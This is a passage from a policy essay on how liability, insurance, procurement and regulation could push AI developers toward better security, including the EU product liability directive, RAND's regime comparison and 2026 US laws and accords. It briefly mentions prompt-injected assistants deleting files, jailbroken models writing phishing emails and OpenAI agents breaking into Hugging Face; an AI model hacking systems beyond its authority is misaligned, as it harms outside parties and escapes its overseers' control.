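Both rules lead the developer to buy the measure. The 2% risk that remains causes outsiders an expected loss of $8 million a year. The victims bear that loss under negligence, but under strict liability the developer bears it and may therefore decide that a very dangerous model isn't worth having.

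Negligence also requires a court to decide what a careful developer would have done, and the experts RAND interviewed couldn't agree on what it takes to stop an attack by a leading state. According to DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), people have long argued about whether negligence or product liability suits software better, with little sign of consensus.

### Harm that nobody pays for

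*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with safety rules. Liability has an advantage when the firm knows more about the risk than the regulator does, because the firm can choose its own precautions. But liability works badly if the firm can't pay for the harm, or if nobody sues it.

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it could cause. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million a year, and it takes into account only 1% of the expected harm.

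*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) finds that negligence handles this somewhat better than strict liability. Suppose a measure that halves the risk costs $800,000 a year. Under strict liability, the developer would refuse it because it would reduce its expected liability by only $500,000. Under negligence, the developer would buy it because a careful firm owes nothing, so the measure would remove the full $1 million. If the same measure cost $30 million, it would still be worthwhile for society, but the developer would refuse it under either rule and risk bankruptcy.

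Even Anthropic, with a stock market value above $1 trillion, might be unable to pay for a disaster that produced a trillion dollars of claims. That value mostly reflects expected future profits, and the disaster would probably destroy much of it. Smaller developers and companies that modify open models are much closer to the example.

Many victims never sue. If a phishing campaign takes $300 from each of a million people, the total is $300 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $300. If the developer pays for only a twentieth of the harm, it will count only a twentieth when deciding how much to spend on security. Courts could multiply the damages by 20 in the cases they do see, but that helps only if the developer can afford the larger award.

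Victims who do sue must normally show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If criminals use three developers' models equally, and nobody can tell which model wrote a particular email, each developer has a one in three chance of being responsible, so all three escape liability. In 1980 California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who had taken it in pregnancy. The daughters often couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. That rule would work badly for misuse of AI, because criminals prefer models with the weakest safeguards, and a careful developer with many customers would pay for a careless rival's failures.

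A developer's own records might show which model a criminal used, so liability gives the developer a reason to keep fewer records, unless the law penalises it for failing to keep them.

Regulation has a different weakness, because regulators don't know enough to choose the right precautions for every firm. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

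### When customers' losses are the wrong bill to send

Liability can work poorly even if the vendor has plenty of money and every victim sues. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) uses a theoretical model to compare three policies: making the vendor pay for customers' losses, making it pay some or all of what customers spend on installing patches, and having the government set a minimum security standard. The results depend heavily on zero-day attacks, in which hackers use a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

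| Zero-day attacks | Customers' patching costs | What works when the vendor can improve its product |
|---|---|---|
| Common | High | Neither kind of liability works well |
| Common | Low | Making the vendor pay part of the patching costs |
| Rare enough | Any | Standards can beat both kinds of liability, though each can help |

Making the vendor pay for losses works badly because the vendor can cheaply reduce what it owes by raising its price so that fewer people use the software. People who would have benefited from it then go without. August's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a short summary of this work, advises against this policy for networked software. Making the vendor pay for patching is more useful because a customer who installs a patch also protects other customers. The vendor could, for example, give a discount to customers who agree to patch promptly.

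Customers do seem to need an incentive to install security fixes. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023), in *Upgraded software and embedded improvements*, tracked the web servers of more than 150,000 American organisations from 2000 to 2018. About 76% of those with severe flaws still hadn't installed an available fix after six months, and news that an update fixed a severe flaw didn't make them install it sooner. A vendor that had to pay for every loss would therefore pay for many that resulted from its customers' neglect.

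This debate only partly fits closed AI models. New jailbreaks appear constantly, so these models often face the equivalent of zero-day attacks, but the developer installs its own fixes and customers have almost no patching costs to share. August and Tunca's case against making vendors pay for losses also considers harm to the software's users. It is weaker for misuse that harms strangers, because society may want the developer to sell less of a dangerous product.

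### How software vendors escaped

In 1993 a construction company, M.A. Mortenson, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a hospital. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The licence limited Timberline's liability to the price of the program, and Washington State's Supreme Court upheld that limit in 2000, even though Timberline had already sent a corrected version to some other customers.

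Strangers never agree to the licence, but in most American states they usually can't sue for negligence if they have lost only money, without injury or damage to property. This economic loss rule sensibly limits liability in cases where, for example, one crashed website costs thousands of other businesses a little money each. But the harm from most software flaws is financial, so the rule blocks many strangers' claims, just as the licence blocks customers' claims.

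Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that the difficulty of writing software with few flaws is a reason for liability, and that ordinary users are too careless about security to demand better products. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004) replied that lawsuits don't always improve products and that developers were already partly responsible for flaws in their software.

Companies that hold personal data do pay for breaches. In 2017 hackers stole the details of more than 140 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in free software. A patch had been available for two months. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, and the volunteers who wrote the software paid nothing. That seems fair in this case, because Equifax could have installed the patch. Schneier's *Information Security and Externalities* proposes sharing liability among the vendor, the attacker, the author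 of the attack tool and the owner of the network, instead of leaving the whole cost with the owner.

Liability therefore can't have done much to improve software. Microsoft reorganised in 2002 while its licences still protected it from liability, and Zoom did so under pressure from users. The threat of a new law may have helped a little. The National Academies panel had some support in the trade press, where eWeek's *Security* argued that vendors should carry most of the burden of security. The Microsoft and Zoom cases show that some vendors improved without liability, but liability might still have worked if anyone had tried it.

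Large customers may now be getting further with claims against software vendors. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta go ahead with a claim of gross negligence, to which liability caps often don't apply.

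### Chip cards in 2015

A change in the rules for American payment cards gives a cleaner test of moving a loss from one firm to another than the British and American cash machines do. Before 1 October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit of it in a shop. On that date, Visa, Mastercard and other networks made the merchant pay if the card had a chip and the merchant had no chip reader. A thief can copy a magnetic stripe, but a chip produces a new code for each payment.

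Merchants responded to the new rule by upgrading their terminals. By Visa's count, about 392,000 American merchant locations accepted chip cards in September 2015, and more than 3 million did by the end of 2018. Counterfeit fraud fell by about 76% at merchants that had upgraded. Petrol stations, whose pumps cost more to replace, got extensions until April 2021, and many of them waited. Banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, so the rule doesn't explain all of the change, but the delay at petrol stations suggests that it mattered.

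Fraud also moved from stores to online and phone purchases. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while online and phone fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total rose by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so some of that increase would have happened without chips. But chip readers don't protect online purchases, where a thief needs only the card number.

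Changing who bears a loss can change what firms buy within a few years. But the card networks knew which card and which shop each fraud involved, they settled disputes under their own contracts without a trial, and most merchants could afford to pay. A victim of AI misuse has none of these advantages. If closed developers had to pay for misuse, some criminals would presumably switch to open models, much as card thieves moved to online fraud.

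### Europe's new product liability law

From 9 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. Victims must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their loss, but they don't have to prove negligence.

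The directive removes several ways software developers could avoid liability. A developer can't use its terms of service to limit its liability under the directive, and it can't reduce that liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a flaw. It can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. If it refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also lower the standard of proof when a case is too technical for the victim to prove fully.

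But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data. They cannot claim for property used only for work, any data used for work, or purely financial losses.

| What goes wrong | Could the victim claim from the developer under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email make an AI assistant delete a user's family photos | Yes, if the assistant was defective |
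| The assistant sends the user's inbox to a stranger | No, because a loss of privacy isn't enough, though data protection law may help |
| Alice loses her savings to a phishing email from a jailbroken model | No, because she lost only money |
| A patient dies after a criminal uses a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital's computers | Possibly, if the family can prove the defect and the link to the death |
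| A model under test breaks into another company's computers | Probably not, because the victim is a company and the model wasn't on sale |

So the directive helps most with attacks on users, which developers already had some commercial reason to guard against, and does little for most victims of misuse. Its exclusion of financial losses also matters for AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they will bear any losses themselves if they give an AI agent their login details.

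Courts will also have to decide whether a model that can be jailbroken is "defective". Under the directive, a court can't call a product defective merely because a better one exists, so Gemini's poor results compared with OpenAI's models wouldn't be enough by themselves. A developer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence is plausible for a completely new method of attack, but not for one that researchers published a year earlier.

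Each country has to pass its own law to apply the directive. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had only begun and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and a press release that week announced that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Private parties normally can't sue each other under an EU directive until national law applies it, so victims in late countries may have to rely on the old rules at first. Models already on the market also stay under the old rules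 unless the developer substantially modifies them.

The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new one in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development, which would fill the gap in the last row of the table. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's Sam Altman also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

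### American courts and developers' terms

American courts have only begun to decide whether an AI model is a product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

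The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, brought similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025. That December, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. The Adams case comes closest to misuse, because the victim wasn't the person using the chatbot. But all three cases concern what a model said to a troubled user, rather than a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a theft.

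The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about the models. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Durbin and Lummis are both leaving the Senate then. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

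Developers' terms of service work much like the old software licences. In 2025 OpenAI's consumer terms limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's limit was the same, except that it counted only six months of payments. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. These limits don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as Alice, so in theory she has a better claim than a paying customer. But she still has to overcome the economic loss rule and prove which model wrote the email.

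### Criminals and stolen weights

An AI developer sued over misuse of its model will argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts are less likely to accept that argument when the crime was foreseeable. In 2003, for example, a federal judge allowed victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001, including people on the ground, to sue the airlines over their security screening. Congress had already limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover, and governments may step in similarly when a whole industry faces ruin.

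AI developers will find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because they publish long reports about it. An injured third party could also use Anthropic's warnings to investors to show that the company knew of the danger.

The nearest precedents for stolen weights involve stolen vehicles. California courts didn't usually hold drivers responsible for a thief's accident just because they had left the key in the car. But in 1964 the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the users of a two-ton truck, who had left it overnight in a rough part of town with the key in the ignition. Thieves were likely there, and a truck that size is dangerous in a thief's hands.

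Both points apply to the weights of a frontier model. But a developer near SL3 hasn't been as careless as a driver who leaves the key in the ignition, so the victim would have to name an affordable measure that would have stopped the thief. The victim would then have to prove that the stolen model did the damage, perhaps years later and in another country. In Europe, the developer could probably also argue that it never put the stolen copy on the market. Liability is therefore weakest for the theft of model weights, one of the failures that could do the most harm.

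### What insurers will cover

Liability insurance pays what a firm owes to other people. If courts made developers pay for outsiders' losses, insurers would charge developers with weak security higher yearly premiums, which the developers could lower by improving. In Shavell's 1986 model, this works if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it can't, an insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one that could lose everything. An insurer could easily check whether two people must approve access to model weights, but not whether staff take overnight alerts seriously.

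Judgment-proof firms also don't want much insurance. In the example with $1 trillion of possible harm, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year, and $99 million of that would insure harm beyond what the developer could pay. A government could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that this tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how much care they take. But no insurer sells $1 trillion of cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower.

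Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Insurers can absorb one large claim, but a flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

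These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. A business without cover might press its supplier for a safer model, but it can't learn from an exclusion which supplier is safer. The exclusion applies however carefully a business chooses its supplier, so choosing well doesn't lower its premium. Europe's directive may widen the gap in cover. A German press release of December 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns insurance brokers that existing business policies may not cover the new claims.

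*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that as AI work becomes cheap, the ability to check it and insure its results will become more valuable. The paper also calls for liability rules that make firms pay for extreme risks, so that reckless competitors can't undercut careful ones. The start-up AIUC already audits AI agents against its own security standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Such audits could give customers the information they lack about prompt injection. An insurer that pays for failures also has more reason to be strict than the issuers of website trust seals had.

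For the largest risks, the American nuclear industry is a possible model. Each reactor operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to more than $15 billion. The law limits their liability beyond that. Operators pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to check one another's safety. A handful of frontier developers could share liability in the same way, but a fund of that size would cover only about 1.5% of a trillion-dollar disaster.

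## Security rules set by large buyers and governments

A minimum standard can work where liability fails, because nobody has to trace the harm or collect payment for it. The standard sets out protections that every covered firm must have, or results it must achieve, and a firm that falls short can lose business or pay a fine even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Someone with power over the firm has to impose the security standard. A large buyer can refuse to buy products that don't meet it. An industry can write it into private contracts and shut out firms that ignore it, as card networks do with merchants. A government can make it law for every firm that sells in the country.

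### How much a standard can demand

If the figures in the Gordon and Loeb example are annual, the hypothetical developer spends $21.6 million a year on security when left alone. A standard that made it spend $94.4 million would leave it about $51 million a year worse off, after counting the losses it avoids. Making it spend $306 million, the best amount for society, would leave it about $256 million a year worse off.

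A buyer whose contracts earn the developer $60 million a year in profit can therefore get the lower level of security but not the higher one, because the developer would give up the contracts rather than provide it. A law can get the higher level, but only if the fine is large and likely enough. A developer that expects inspectors to catch it one time in four will ignore the higher standard unless the fine is above $1 billion.

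A security standard can work even on a developer that couldn't pay the damages if it were sued, because the developer can still afford to require two people to approve access to its weights. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold US agencies systems with security flaws while saying they met federal requirements. The government didn't have to show that anyone had broken into the systems.

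Standards have weaknesses of their own. A firm can meet every requirement and ignore dangers the standard doesn't cover. An auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. And attackers change their methods faster than committees rewrite rules.

### The Orange Book

In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The ratings ran from D, for systems that met none of the higher levels, to A1, which required mathematical proof that a system's design followed its security policy. The National Security Agency evaluated products at the government's expense. A 1987 policy required federal agencies' shared computers to have at least a C2 rating by 1992. C2 meant individual logins and records of who had done what.

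Vendors did add those features, and the agency's published list of evaluated products shows which ones. Few went much further. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building an A1 system for its VAX computers, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales. Steve Lipner, who led the project, later helped create Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle.

Evaluation was also slow. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, and it got its C2 rating in December 1999, about two months before Windows 2000 went on sale. An agency that insisted on rated software had to buy old software, and many agencies bought unrated products anyway.

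The international Common Criteria then replaced the Orange Book, and vendors hired the evaluators themselves. Windows 2000 passed at the fourth of seven levels in October 2002. The evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, which wasn't true on the internet. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through Windows 2000 computers.

The government's buying power got vendors to add security features, but there is little sign that it reduced the number of flaws. We can't rule out that it did, because nobody counted flaws in rated and unrated systems on equal terms.

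### The card networks' rules for merchants

Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks agreed on a common security standard in December 2004, after years of thefts of card data. The standard has 12 main requirements. If a merchant ignores them, the networks can fine its bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. In extreme cases, the merchant can lose the right to take cards, which would put most shops out of business.

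Large merchants responded quickly to that threat. By Visa's count, about three quarters of the largest American merchants had passed an assessment by the end of 2007, up from roughly an eighth in early 2006. Software vendors changed too. Many payment programs had kept the full contents of each card's magnetic stripe, which is all a thief needs to copy the card. Visa began listing programs that didn't keep this data, and from July 2010 it required American merchants to use only programs that had passed a security check.

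Passing an assessment was much easier than staying secure. Verizon, whose staff assess companies against the standard, reported that 55% of organisations were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016 and only 28% in 2019. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen the details of 40 million cards. The card networks responded to such cases by saying that no breached company had been compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that the standard works, because an investigator who knows that thieves got in can nearly always find a requirement the company had let lapse.

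Some of the checks were also poor. Sazzadur Rahaman and two co-authors, whose test is cited in the RAND study by Mitch and colleagues, built an online shop with deliberate flaws and hired approved scanning services to inspect it. None of the six services fully followed the official guidelines, and some certified the shop while serious flaws remained. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one violation on 86% of them.

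The card standard therefore has the clearest evidence of changing what firms do, but weaker evidence of preventing theft. The networks and their banks also bore much of the cost of fraud, so the people who wrote the rules were protecting their own money. That advantage would be hard to reproduce for AI.

### The American order of 2021

In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to get into nine US agencies and about 100 companies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that made secure development a condition of selling software to the government. The standards agency NIST wrote the list of practices, and vendors had to sign a form stating that they followed them. The government published the final form in March 2024, almost three years after the order.

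A signed form costs much less than an inspection but gives correspondingly less assurance. In January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden ordered vendors to submit evidence that officials could check. President Trump dropped that requirement in June 2025. In January 2026, the White House budget office also withdrew the government-wide requirement that agencies collect the forms, saying it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what to ask for and may still use the form. NIST's list of practices also remains in place.

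It is hard to tell what the order achieved, because the main evidence of what vendors did is their own promises. They signed the forms, and many began listing the outside components in their products. The universal requirement lasted less than two years after the form appeared, which is too short for a fair test. Its withdrawal also shows that a new administration can remove procurement rules without asking Congress, and a vendor that expects this has less reason to make expensive changes.

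### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is harder to undo, and it covers nearly every product with software in it that anyone sells in Europe, from baby monitors to operating systems. Its dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The law came into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Countries could begin appointing the bodies that will test products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
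| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including security by design and free security updates |

From December 2027, a manufacturer may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw, and it must normally supply security updates for at least five years. The largest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but riskier products, such as firewalls, sometimes need an outside assessor.

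Companies have been preparing, but there can't be good evidence about the security of their products before the main duties begin. The law would also reach only part of the AI industry. It covers an app on a customer's phone and any remote service the app needs to work. It generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a browser, or the computers on which a developer trains its next model.

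### RAND's comparison of regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American systems of security rules, covering chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, and two kinds of sensitive government information held by contractors. They also drew on FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. They concluded that such a system needs four things: an organisation with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, independent checks, and penalties. Weakness in any of the four tended to leave gaps:

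- **Authority.** The electric grid's industry body ran a voluntary scheme that some companies didn't fully follow. Congress made the rules enforceable in 2005, after a huge blackout in 2003.
- **Staff.** The office that enforces the health-records rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. FedRAMP was so slow to approve services that some agencies used unapproved ones.
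- **Requirements.** The Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants found it irrelevant. Its power to enforce the rules expired in 2023.
- **Checks.** Defense contractors used to vouch for their own security. A 2019 audit of a sample found that they didn't consistently use the required controls, including a second proof of identity at login.

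Requirements can also be too rigid or too loose. A precise rule is easy to check, but it may not fit the site. For example, requiring a fence around every store of dangerous chemicals makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where locks on the building would protect the chemicals better. A rule that states only the goal avoids this problem, but an inspector then has to judge whether the firm's plan is good enough. RAND's security levels combine the two approaches.

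Mitch and colleagues then set out four options for frontier AI:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law for all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval needed to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

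Under the first option, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, try to break into their systems and protect whistleblowers. It could fine a developer or suspend its operations. The second option would extend FedRAMP to AI. Under the third, developers would write their own rules and publish a list of the developers that met them. The fourth would set no requirements, but the government would share intelligence and help vet staff.

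The ratings are judgments, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data on security to say which existing system works best. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI companies. Their high rating for compliance under the first option also looks generous given their own cases, because the rules for health records and chemical plants were laws too. But the health-records rules cover more than a million organisations, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a small team of inspectors could visit each developer several times a year.

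Mitch and colleagues argue that the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks AI could become, and that strict law makes the most sense for someone who expects catastrophes. As the example at the start of this section shows, the federal-approval option is limited because it can get a developer to spend only as much on security as federal business is worth to it, which may be far less than protection against a capable state would cost.

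### What binds AI developers in December 2026

Several laws now include security duties for frontier developers. The important difference between them is who decides how much security is enough.

| Rule | Who sets the level of security | Heaviest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Mostly the developer | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has been able to enforce it since August |
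| California's SB 53 | The developer | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US defense procurement law | The Pentagon | Loss of contracts, and damages for false claims | In force for sensitive government data; the rules for AI systems depend on the Pentagon |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and the computers that hold it, but doesn't define "adequate". The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires them to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Drafts of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each developer choose the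 level. A company that plans for criminals and disloyal employees, and decides that it can't yet stop foreign intelligence services, may well satisfy the code.

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety plan that describes how they protect the weights of unreleased models, though they may redact details that would help a thief. New York's law largely copies this approach and adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

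These state laws punish a developer for breaking its own promises, so the easiest way to comply is to promise less. Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers it committed to defending against in May 2025, before either law existed, and neither would have stopped it. California does require a developer to publish any important change to its plan within 30 days and explain the reason, so the developer can't abandon the plan quietly. This is somewhat useful to buyers and journalists, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security.

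The fines also differ greatly in size. For the hypothetical developer, going from its own preferred spending to the best level for society costs $256 million a year, so a $1 million fine would have little effect. If the developer had $20 billion in revenue, Europe's largest fine would be $600 million, and it would raise its spending to that level if it thought it had at least a 43% chance of being fined otherwise. However, Europe's rules don't clearly require the level of spending that is best for society.

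The Pentagon could write the strictest rules. Its existing rules protect the government's sensitive data on contractors' computers but don't necessarily cover a developer's own model weights. The defense law for 2026 goes further by directing the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI systems it buys, covering theft, tampering and disloyal staff, and allows it to put them into contracts. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would create new reporting duties for large AI contractors. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill's guidance would be voluntary.

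A government can also use its buying power to press a developer to loosen its restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about how the model could be used, not about securing it against theft.

### The White House accord

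On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
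2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This is a sensible structure. The first layer addresses the July break-ins directly, and managers can hide less from a board committee that also hears from the auditor. But the layers mainly cover what models do rather than model theft. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will write the rules that their auditors apply.

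Judged by RAND's test, the accord has the beginnings of independent checks but no detailed requirements, no authority outside the industry and no penalties. It could still matter if it made companies do something new, but Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the signatories had already adopted several of its practices, and that OpenAI's controls hadn't stopped its agents from reaching Hugging Face. Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race between developers.

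The accord leaves room for later laws, and the signatories disagree with the White House about how much it settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The electric grid's rules were also voluntary at first, and became compulsory only after a blackout affected tens of millions of people.

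### Bills that haven't passed

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most ambitious was a Senate draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the pending FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

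By the day of the accord, the Senate talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. A Republican objection also blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill to make safety reviews of AI models mandatory. The Senate did pass another of Warner's bills, on cybersecurity in health care (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators were evidently willing to act on security in an industry that already had federal rules.

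The executive branch has kept some tools of its own. The Executive Office of the President's 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks of AI models. Officials could use these secret tests to see things that a developer's public scores don't show, but a test becomes a standard only when failing it has consequences.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of protecting incumbents

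In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside developers, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and a broader slowing of frontier development. He made the proposal on 30 November, when Democrats were due to take over both houses of Congress in January. Anthropic has begun to follow some of these voluntarily. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because that might let authoritarian states get ahead.

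Protecting weights isn't one of the five, but the limits on speed could indirectly help. Developers resist isolated networks mostly because isolation slows research. If every developer had to wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to build the next one, a careful developer could spend part of that time on slower, safer procedures without falling behind its rivals, though it would still have to pay for the equipment.

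Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that recruits can see, such as publishing risk reports. Before joining, recruits can't easily compare how well companies guard their weights, so competition for recruits probably does less to improve weight security.

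Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry has a sound economic basis. A standard that cost every developer $100 million a year would equal 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $500 million.

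A threshold like California's can exempt small companies, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. Companies that publish their models' weights cannot keep them secret, so a strict secrecy requirement would amount to a ban on open release, which would benefit closed developers. Europe's code partly avoids this by exempting a model from its security commitment if someone has already openly released a more capable one.

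One test of whether a company backs a rule only to keep out competitors is whether the rule would make the company itself change anything. A law that required only what the accord describes would change little for the signatories, because they already do much of it. A law that required SL4 would be expensive for Anthropic, which has refused to promise that level on its own. Anthropic's lobbying falls somewhere between the two. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic could still sell a model that helps with ordinary fraud, but the rule could also stop it from releasing its most valuable product, which suggests that keeping out competitors is not its only aim.

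Whether Congress will act is still uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders support a bill but may face White House resistance. Trump could veto it, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override the veto.
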